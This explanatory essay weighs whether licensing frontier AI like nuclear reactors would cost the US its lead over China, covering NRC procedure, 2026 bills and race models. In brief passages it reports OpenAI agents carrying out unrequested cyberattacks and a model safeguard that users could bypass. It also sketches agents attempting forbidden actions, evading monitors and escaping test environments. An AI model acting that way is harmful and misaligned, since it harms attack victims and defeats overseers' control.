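# Would regulating AI like nuclear power hand leadership to China?

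## The argument that strict AI rules would help China

American politicians and technology executives disagree about whether strict regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) would cause the United States to lose its lead over China, and some cite the history of nuclear power. On 14 June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed an independent AI safety agency "like the nuclear commission or FERC". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed and inspected US civilian reactors since 1975, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate trade in electricity and gas. Blake Scholl, head of the aircraft maker Boom, replied that the NRC had blocked new nuclear power and handed the future of energy to China. The news aggregator Digg carried both posts.

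Two days earlier the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to disable two of its models worldwide. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a flaw that let users bypass one model's safeguards, Tom's Hardware reported. So how far a government should control such companies was already under debate. Like Khanna, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) looked to the NRC, citing it in September when he called for a new federal agency in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. Under nuclear-style regulation, an AI developer would need a regulator's approval, based on evidence of safety, before building or operating a system, and would have to accept inspections afterwards.

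Such rules would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models count as frontier changes quickly, so whoever writes a rule has to decide whether it covers only the newest models or all models above a fixed level of ability. Developers train these models on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and need more chips to run them for customers. This computing power, known as compute, uses a great deal of electricity, which is one reason disputes about AI policy often become disputes about chips and power grids.

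### Five premises

Scholl's reply was about energy. Getting from there to a conclusion about AI takes some further steps, and in full the argument has five premises:

1. Nuclear regulation stopped reactor building in the United States.
2. China took the lead in nuclear energy as a result.
3. Similar rules would slow American AI by a comparable amount.
4. China would not slow down too.
5. Losing the lead in AI would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

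If all five are true, the United States should not regulate frontier AI the way it regulates reactors.

The premises about reactors are evidence for the prediction that licensing would slow American AI. Someone who came to doubt them could look for other evidence, such as the approval of new drugs, and keep the conclusion. But the argument cannot do without its claims about AI itself. The United States would keep its lead if licensing delayed American developers only a little, or if Chinese developers slowed down by as much as the Americans. And if the rules prevented something worse than falling to second place, they would be worth having even if the United States lost its lead.

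Researchers can test the claim that regulation stopped American reactor building (premise 1) against construction records, which show when utilities ordered and cancelled reactors, what each reactor cost, and how builders fared in countries with other regulators. But it is hard to separate the effects of the rules from those of everything else that changed in the same years, such as demand for electricity and the cost of borrowing.

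Premise 2, that China took the lead as a result, is a claim about cause as well as about who is ahead. China might have built just as many reactors if American utilities had never stopped building them. The relevant evidence is whether the Chinese programme won engineers, suppliers or foreign orders that American companies would otherwise have kept, or grew mostly on demand at home.

The claim that similar rules would slow American AI by a comparable amount (premise 3) is a forecast. Evidence for it comes from other industries in which a regulator must approve a product before sale, and from the AI rules and pauses that governments and companies have already tried. The effect on the American lead depends on whether the rules delay each release or slow development itself. In June 2026 Sacks put that lead at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could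 lose AI race to China*. If a regulator took three months to approve each model, and developers carried on with the next model while they waited, every American release would come three months late and the lead would shrink once, to between three and six months. If the rules instead slowed development by a quarter, a year's work would yield what nine months' work used to. The lead would then shrink by three months every year and disappear in two to three years, assuming Chinese developers kept their pace. Scholl's account of reactor construction is worse than either case, because in it American construction stopped altogether.

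The claim that China would not slow down too (premise 4) depends on whether the Chinese government and Chinese companies would choose to slow down, and whether they could keep their pace without fast American progress to learn from and copy. Race theory, the branch of game theory in which competitors trade safety against speed, can identify the conditions under which a country that holds back alone will lose. Whether those conditions hold depends on facts about China, and the evidence includes its own AI rules and the effect of American export controls on its supply of chips.

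Premise 5, that losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent, is the hardest to test. It compares two harms that have not happened, and people who agree on the probabilities may still weigh the harms differently. Supporters of the argument address both harms. Trump stresses how bad losing would be, saying in September 2026 that "we're going to be put in a very bad position" (Phillips, 2026, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, Washington Post). Sacks argues that the danger from AI is small, and told CBS News that the fear of it was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

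### Ahead in what?

The premise about losing the lead also depends on what leadership in AI means. It can mean the best models, the most compute, the widest use, the largest market share or a military advantage, and people who warn of losing the lead seldom say which they mean.

When Sacks puts the American lead at six to nine months, he means that Chinese models match the best American ones that much later. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came first in a public ranking of models' skill at coding the visible part of websites. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks found this "concerning" and noted that no Chinese model had done it before. At other times he has meant a lead in compute. MeriTalk reported that he told an audience the United States needed the most compute, and ideally "a large compute differential"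 over China, and that getting it was "about permitting and power generation". He thought China had the advantage in power because it had doubled its grid in a decade while the American grid had hardly grown.

Leadership can also mean putting AI to use. In a conversation published by his venture capital firm a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen rated the United States very highly at inventing technology but treated deploying it as a separate matter, because an invention does little for a country that cannot use it. Market share can also shift independently. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that by late June 2026 Chinese models held several of the top places in the usage rankings of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and attributed this to customers' wish to cut costs. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at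 Stanford University, puts the most emphasis on military leadership, citing Project Maven, through which the Pentagon uses AI to analyse battlefield data.

These differences affect how much the nuclear comparison can prove. A licensing rule for frontier models would first affect who has the best models. It would do little to the power grid, where Sacks sees China's strength. China's lead in nuclear energy is in building reactors, which in Andreessen's terms is deployment. If Scholl is right about reactors, his account shows something about how regulation affects construction, but it doesn't establish that research on new models responds the same way.

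### Who makes the argument

Donald Trump made this argument briefly on 13 September 2026, when a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. A day earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, Associated Press, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said "we can put guardrails", but named none. *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of 'sick conspiracy'* (Irish Times, 2026) reported a harder line, in which Trump himself was the only guardrail that AI needed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House,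 was closer to Trump's milder position. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", but none that would make the country "lose our edge" to China, according to a fuller version of the Associated Press report published by AsiaOne (2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

Sacks has made this argument at the greatest length. He was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In January he worried that 1,200 different state laws on AI could make the United States lose the race, Fortune (2026) reported. On 8 June, six days before Khanna's post, he said the same of "an FDA for AI", a body that would work like the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before they can be sold. Fox Business quoted him as adding that with so short a lead, "every month counts".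 In a July post he complained of a push for federal agencies to approve models before release and warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", which is almost identical to premise 4. Axios read the post as a possible reply to Anthropic, which had asked Congress five weeks earlier to let the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

Sacks's answer to Amodei and Altman in September is harder to reconcile with this argument. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the two companies to slow down if they wished, since they were the frontier. He refused them an exemption from antitrust law and an approval process that would take precedence over product liability, the law that makes a seller pay for the damage a defective product does. If every month counts against China, Sacks should have objected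 to a voluntary pause as much as to a delay imposed by a regulator. His September position makes more sense if he cared about who should decide whether to slow down and suspected, as he had already said in July, that large companies want regulation because it keeps competitors out.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the military case by saying, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots". His remark supports premise 5, and he assumes that somebody will build the robots. Phillips points out that Cruz is also working with Democrats on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks from AI. Cruz therefore does not think that every AI law helps China.

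Andreessen made the nuclear half of the argument some time before Scholl did. In the a16z conversation, held during Joe Biden's presidency, he recalled Richard Nixon's plan for 1,000 new nuclear plants and said that the creation of the NRC "guarantees that won't happen". (He also credited Nixon with creating the commission, but it opened in January 1975, after Nixon had resigned.) This is an extreme form of premise 1, because it treats the regulator's existence as enough to stop construction. On AI, he advised the government to leave the technology alone and regulate its uses, most of which existing law already covers. A drug designed by AI, for example, needs FDA approval like any other. He did not say there that the NRC had given China its lead in nuclear energy. He expected the United States and China to dominate AI between them, and probably energy too.

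The Hoover Institution uses China's own history as a warning. Nineteenth-century China resisted railways and factories for fear of social upheaval, and within decades it could not match its rivals' economies or armies. The institution expects overregulation to slow American growth "while others raced ahead" and to drive away researchers and investors, possibly to rival countries. The reactor story has no equivalent to that departure, because a reactor has to stand near the customers who use its power, whereas an AI laboratory can move. However, nineteenth-century China resisted the technologies themselves, which goes much further than requiring proof of safety first.

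Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both reject the view that regulation would hand China the lead. Toner does so in a Foreign Affairs article that CSET summarises, and Marcus does so in *An open letter to David Sacks*.

### A strong version and a weak version

The strong version of this argument is that any binding rule on frontier AI would hand leadership to China, and the weak version is that rules as heavy as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's would.

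The slogans suggest the strong version. "Whoever wins AI wins" leaves no room for a rule that causes even a week's delay, and "every month counts" leaves very little. Trump's December 2025 executive order, which weakened state AI laws, said American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as quoted in Fortune. His early June 2026 order set up a voluntary way for companies to share advanced models with the government before wide release. A reasonable argument for moving from the weak version to the strong one is that light rules grow heavy. Johnson, quoted by Phillips, expressed that worry when he spoke of the "reflex of legislative bodies" to produce red tape. This argument needs some evidence that regulators actually behave this way.

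Most of these people make a weaker claim when they go into detail. Sacks wants Congress to replace the state laws with "one rulebook", according to Fox Business, and he relies on product liability, which is binding law even though it applies only after harm has occurred. The Hoover Institution wants clear guidelines and wants AI systems tested for fairness and reliability. Cruz has his bill, and Andreessen supports regulating uses of AI. They share an objection to approval in advance, or to a burden they consider excessive.

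Scholl's example can support only the weak version, because the NRC is a single case of heavy regulation and provides no evidence about light regulation. Even the weak version may not apply to Khanna's proposal. He named FERC alongside the NRC, and FERC mainly regulates rates and the terms on which companies use pipelines and power lines. Sunstein, who also started from the NRC, wrote that his commission could be "relatively weak" or "extraordinarily powerful", depending on the duties Congress gave it.

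## What regulating AI like nuclear power would involve

A company that wants to run a reactor in the United States needs the NRC's consent at several stages and must itself supply the evidence that the reactor is safe. Most reactors now running needed two approvals. The company first applied for a construction permit, with a preliminary safety analysis and a study of the plant's environmental effects. Government engineers reviewed the analysis and sent back questions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts separate from the staff, gave its own opinion, and a licensing board held a public hearing. Once it had the permit, the company could build, finishing the design as it went. It then applied for an operating licence with a final safety analysis, which the staff and the committee also reviewed. Neighbours and others with a stake could ask for another hearing.

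Under this procedure a company had spent most of its money before it knew whether it could run the plant. In 1989 the NRC added an alternative. A reactor vendor can have a standard design certified once, and later customers can use it without reopening the questions the NRC has settled. The customer applies for a combined licence, a single approval to build and operate. The licence lists inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the NRC has to confirm the results before anyone loads fuel. Approval can still be slow. Southern Nuclear applied for a combined licence for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. For much of that time the NRC was also reviewing changes to the reactor's certified design.

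The applicant pays roughly $300 for each hour NRC staff spend on the review, so a longer review means higher fees as well as a longer delay. Owners also pay an annual fee of several million dollars for each operating reactor. At least two NRC inspectors normally work full time at every plant, where they can watch the control room, read maintenance records and go where they like without notice. The licence specifies when operators must shut down, for example after a backup pump has been out of service for too long. The NRC can also order a shutdown, as it did in March 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut until 1989.

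Parts of this system are changing. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. When Scholl and Andreessen blame the NRC for the lack of new reactors, they mean how it worked before this order.

### How the NRC judges safety

The NRC sets legal limits on radiation doses and also requires plants to reduce doses as far below those limits as is reasonable, given the available technology and the cost of each improvement. This rule is known as ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". A plant whose workers are all within the limits still has to consider adding a shield or shortening shifts. Critics blame the rule for part of the rise in reactor costs, because it never defines when a plant is safe enough. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to keep adding safeguards, as long as the cost was reasonable, even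 after a model had passed every required test.

For accidents, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of each chain of failures that could lead to one. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid once every 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 a year. It then relies on two diesel generators to run the cooling pumps, and each generator fails to start one time in 50. If they fail independently of each other, both fail one time in 2,500. Suppose that in a tenth of those cases nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. The frequency of this accident is

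0.05 × (0.02 × 0.02) × 0.1 = 0.000002 a year,

or once in 500,000 years. Analysts repeat the exercise for every chain they can identify and add up the results. The NRC's benchmark for the total is one damaged core per reactor in 10,000 years.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the generators fail independently. If one grid failure in 1,000 comes with something that disables both generators, such as a flood, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, making the accident three and a half times as likely. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators.

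An AI developer could attempt the same kind of calculation by taking how often an AI agent tries something forbidden, then multiplying by the chance that an automated monitor misses the attempt and the chance that the agent escapes its closed test environment. These figures would be much harder to get, because diesel generators have decades of records behind them, while each new model is in effect a new component. The failures may also not be independent if the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, because the two may share a blind spot. A regulator that insisted on figures as good as the NRC's might be unable to approve anything for a long time.

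A less numerical method is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator looks for flaws in the argument. British nuclear regulation relies on safety cases, and American applicants submit a safety analysis that serves much the same purpose.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked on nuclear plants, argued for assessing AI this way in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an October 2023 article for Time. AI executives had been comparing the dangers of their technology to nuclear ones, and Altman had asked for licensing. Khlaaf replied that a nuclear licence comes with nuclear safety engineering, which requires the operator to identify the hazards and show that it has controlled them before the plant runs. Her argument is awkward for any company that uses the comparison to stress how powerful its products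 are but would not accept the same burden of proof.

When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team in October 2026, he argued in an essay for The Atlantic that AI laboratories need what nuclear engineers call defence in depth, which means layers of redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, according to the AFP report in Japan Today, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*), but he thought that approach no longer worked for systems this capable. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and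 working more with outside testers.

A company could adopt everything Robinson recommends without a regulator. It would lose some speed, since he wants slow, careful planning at a company he describes as sprinting from one launch to the next. But it would avoid the wait for permission that Scholl complains about with the NRC.

### A licensing scheme for AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) gives the most detailed account of what licensing could look like. Its model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each type of aircraft, but the sequence resembles the NRC's two approvals. A developer that plans to train a model using more than a certain large amount of compute first needs a Training Authorization. The developer describes the model, gives a timeline and estimates how the model's abilities will grow during training, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security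 measures. During training, which is monitored, the developer and regulator draw up a list of requirements for release and a set of experiments to test each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that lists the conditions for release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

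Parts of this process would be faster than NRC licensing. The regulator and the applicant would settle the requirements during training, so that step would add no delay. The regulator would also have few models to examine, because only a handful of companies can afford to train one above the threshold. And the process as described involves only the regulator and the applicant, without the public hearings that reactor applicants face.

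*Certified Safe* lists the need to minimise "regulatory overhead to preserve American AI innovation" among five major challenges. It recommends that agencies and companies research ways to reduce the burden before the scheme begins, but treats this as less urgent than better tests of models and clearer conditions for release. That order makes sense for someone designing a safety regime, but it will not reassure Sacks, who thinks every month counts. The paper's main precedent is the FAA, which it credits with holding deaths in American commercial aviation to two between 2010 and 2024. That is evidence that certification can go with safety, but it doesn't show how long certification delays a new aircraft.

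The NRC's detailed rules took decades to accumulate, and AI has nothing like them yet. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, advise governments to begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, to monitor closely how companies comply, and to add more specific rules later. They reason that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them. Developers would have less certainty, and broad principles cost more to enforce. This approach could shorten or lengthen the timetable. A company would not have to satisfy rules written for last year's models, but it might not know what would satisfy the regulator until it asked.

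### The proposals of late 2026

Congress had passed no such scheme by early December 2026, though the prospects had improved. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want a bill, though the White House may be unenthusiastic.

In a June essay, Amodei asked for something close to licensing. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory testing and auditing for frontier models, as for cars, aircraft and drugs. If a model failed, he wanted its release "blocked or reversed". He published the essay together with a legislative proposal from Anthropic on model testing.

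By September he was more worried about the speed of development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly doing the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
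- Companies in democratic countries, with government support, would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

The embedded evaluators resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, although Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would come from independent organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, whereas resident inspectors are government employees backed by a regulator's powers. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators.

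In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He therefore shares the fear that China could take the lead, but denies that his rules would cause this. According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he reasons that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In September he had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. Sacks estimates that the whole American lead is shorter than that, so Amodei's plan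 also depends on slowing China.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It does not require developers to get anyone's approval. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no state rule sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

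On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for California, along with compulsory third-party oversight, a cap on recursive self-improvement and an emergency power for the state to shut down AI systems (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026). Independent monitors would work inside the laboratories, and officials could intervene in a company's work if they found that its models were at risk of going rogue (Political Wire, *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as 'Template' for Washington*, 2026). These are recommendations for a law that the legislature has yet to write. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on it from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). According to Moses, California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed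 them up.

The FRONTIER Act has gone through two versions in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers buy more chips. The bill would have required the largest developers to undergo continuing assessment by independent verification organisations, and allowed the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a suspension order could apply to models a company was using only internally.

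The July bill would have licensed verifiers rather than developers. These organisations would judge whether a developer's safety plan would be adequate if followed. It is as if the NRC licensed engineering firms to review utilities' safety programmes and let the utilities build without a permit. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this approach to writing technical standards into law. Trahan's revised version, outlined in November without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, leaves states free to pass stronger laws, which the July version would have restricted. It also names recursive self-improvement as a source of catastrophic risk. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it still has no binding federal safety standards.

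Two stricter bills appeared by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this "a full-on licensing regime", and think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and a federal AI centre could limit how fast their abilities grew. Most of the provisions would take effect after 18 months, but the power to order emergency halts would start almost immediately.

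A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders goes beyond licensing. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a poor comparison for this bill because it decides which reactors may run.

| Scheme | Needs approval first | Reported or inspected | Who can order a halt |
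|---|---|---|---|
| NRC rules for reactors | Construction and operation | Resident inspectors, incident reports | The NRC |
| *Certified Safe* | Training above a compute threshold, then release | Monitoring of training, safety measures after release | The regulator, by refusing authorisation or certification |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Testing by independent verifiers | The federal government |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No separate licence, but models must meet government standards before internal or outside use | Government evaluators inside companies | The Secretary of Commerce |
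| Amodei's proposals | Passing safety tests before release (June essay) | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators | The government, by blocking or reversing a release (June essay) |
| California's November plan | Depends on how the legislature writes the baseline standards | Third-party oversight, monitors inside laboratories | State officials |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No general approval | Independent verification | The federal government, for dangerous models |
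| California's SB 53 (in force) | Nothing | Published safety plans, incident reports | Nobody, under this law |

### How much delay each would cause

A three-month wait for approval of each finished model shrinks the lead only once, as long as the developer works on the next model meanwhile. But if the developer must also wait another three months for the regulator to authorise training, a new generation of models that used to take six months would take nine. The developer would then make eight months' worth of its former progress each year, and a rival that kept its pace would gain four months on it. A lead of six to nine months would disappear in about two years.

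The rule on training therefore matters more than the rule on release, even when the two reviews take equally long. It would slow developers less if they could apply for the next authorisation while still training the current model. But they would have to estimate the abilities of a model they had barely begun to design, and *Certified Safe* itself warns that new abilities can appear unpredictably. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use could have a similar effect to a rule on training, because developers use their newest models to help build the next ones.

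An emergency power to order a halt would cause little delay until someone used it. If the chance of a two-month halt were one in ten each year, companies would lose an average of six days a year. They might lose somewhat more time by being careful to avoid an order, though the power is partly meant to encourage that caution. Reports and audits take up staff time but need not delay a release, and the rules already in force give some evidence of how large that burden is.

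Deadlines could also limit the delay. In 1938, American drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject a new drug. The limit rose to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. *Certified Safe* tells this history to show why regulators needed more power. The history also gives some support to Johnson's worry about red tape, since the waiting period tripled within a generation. But the increase followed a disaster, and a disaster could also bring heavy rules to an industry that had started with none.

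Speed limits are different because they are meant to cause delay. Anyone who supports a cap on recursive self-improvement has already accepted that it will slow American AI. The size of the slowdown depends on where the government sets the cap, so NRC records can't be used to estimate it. Supporters of a cap disagree with Sacks about whether China would slow down as well and whether the extra time is worth the risk.

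What happened to American reactors is therefore most relevant to *Certified Safe*, which requires approval at two stages, and then to the MONITOR Act and Amodei's June proposal, which require clearance before release. It is less relevant to the revised FRONTIER Act, under which a developer could keep training and releasing models unless the government stepped in. It has almost no bearing on SB 53, because under similar rules a utility would have had to publish its safety plans and report its accidents, but would not have needed the NRC's permission to build.

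## Theory: when regulating alone loses a race

On 8 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. He was talking about a complete stop, but most proposals before Congress would slow developers down or make them wait. A country with a lead can impose some rules like these without losing it. How strict they can be depends mainly on how much they slow development itself and on whether the country's rival slows down too.

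### How long a lead lasts

The figures here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the best American models are eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Rules then cut the pace of American development by a share s, while China keeps its pace. Each month China does a full month's work and the United States does 1 − s of one, so the gap closes by s a month and the lead lasts

8/s months.

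The lead lasts 80 months, or nearly seven years, if s is 10 per cent, and 16 months if s is 50 per cent. A light rule would therefore lose the race only if it slowed development far more than it appears to, or if the race went on for many years.

Chinese developers also learn from American ones. They read American research, build on open models and practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. To the extent that they rely on this, a slower American frontier slows them as well. Call this the follower effect, and let c be the share of an American slowdown that carries over to China. China then slows by c times s, and the lead lasts

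8/(s(1 − c)) months.

If China matches half of the slowdown (c = 1/2), the two figures double to 160 and 32 months, and if it matches all of it (c = 1), the lead never closes.

ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes a September 2026 analysis that takes a position close to that last case. The analysis compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls, who has to slow down when the boat does. But unlike the skier, a Chinese company with enough chips and good researchers might overtake the leader. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives reasons to put c well below 1: distillation improves a model only up to a point, and Chinese laboratories have published real innovations of their own.

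A constant c is also too simple, because a company that is far behind has more to copy than one that has nearly caught up. Suppose, again as an illustration, that Chinese laboratories working alone would move at 60 per cent of the present American pace, and that copying adds five percentage points for each month they are behind. At eight months behind, copying adds 40 points and they match the American pace. If American developers slow by 10 per cent, China needs only 30 points from copying to match them, so the gap shrinks to six months and stays there. If they slow by half, China's unaided pace is faster than theirs, and it draws level after about 32 months. On these assumptions, the small slowdown loses a quarter of the lead and the large one loses all of it. The threshold for losing the whole lead is the pace China could sustain with nobody to copy, which is hard to measure while China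 is behind.

A fixed review before release, by contrast, shortens the lead in public models only once and leaves the lead inside the laboratories unchanged. It may also slow copying, since outsiders can't distil a model they have no access to. *America First*, an essay on Substack, makes a related argument, which it calls speculation, that coordination between American laboratories might slow the release of new abilities, and with it the progress of open models elsewhere, while preserving the American lead.

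### If AI speeds up AI research

All of this assumes that research moves at a steady pace. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. If research keeps accelerating, a one-month lag will represent more and more progress. Suppose research speed doubles every six months. A developer that loses one month at the start is still one month behind two years later, but by then a month of research achieves what 16 months did at the start.

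For someone worried about China, the most dangerous kind of rule is one that stops only American research from speeding up. Suppose a strict cap held American research at a constant pace, while China's started at the same pace and doubled every year. In the first six months, China would gain a little over one month's worth of work at the old pace, which might look harmless. By the end of the year, it would have gained more than five months' worth, and an eight-month American lead would be gone after a little over 14 months. But if American laboratories benefit more from AI assistance because they have more compute, their lead would grow by itself, and they could give up some of that growth without falling behind.

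Amodei's proposed speed limit is milder than a cap of that kind. In November he suggested that a company that develops a significantly more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic has said it will try a wait of 14 days. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has estimated the effects of such waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, looked at two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

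A wait of 60 to 90 days on every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of very wide distributions. The second milestone slips further because the company has to wait again at every step, and each wait postpones the help it would have had with the next step.

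In Lifland's model, delaying a pretraining run, the large first stage of training, by six weeks would delay the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days if other research continued, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. Losing the newest model's help for two weeks could therefore set a company back more than postponing a training run for six. A legislator who wanted to protect the American lead would first check whether a bill affects how companies use new models internally.

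If China kept its pace, the longer wait would use up about half of an eight-month lead by the second milestone. Lifland would still prefer a longer wait. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, six more generations of models, over which the waits would add up to only 84 days.

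### A formal model of the race

Arithmetic shows when a country would lose its lead, but not why developers would take risks to keep one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI causes a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 runs a 30 per cent risk.

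A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest version is the one in which nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. With n teams, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times e. The price is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n. Gain and price balance when

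safety = μ/(e × n),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own skill, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

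| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any skill level | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information can make the race in this model more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners. Teams that know nothing have neither reason. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's skill than for each to know only its own. And when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

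The version in which everyone knows everything best fits the United States and China, since public rankings constantly compare their models. In that version the leader always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, capped at full safety. If it chose any more safety, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

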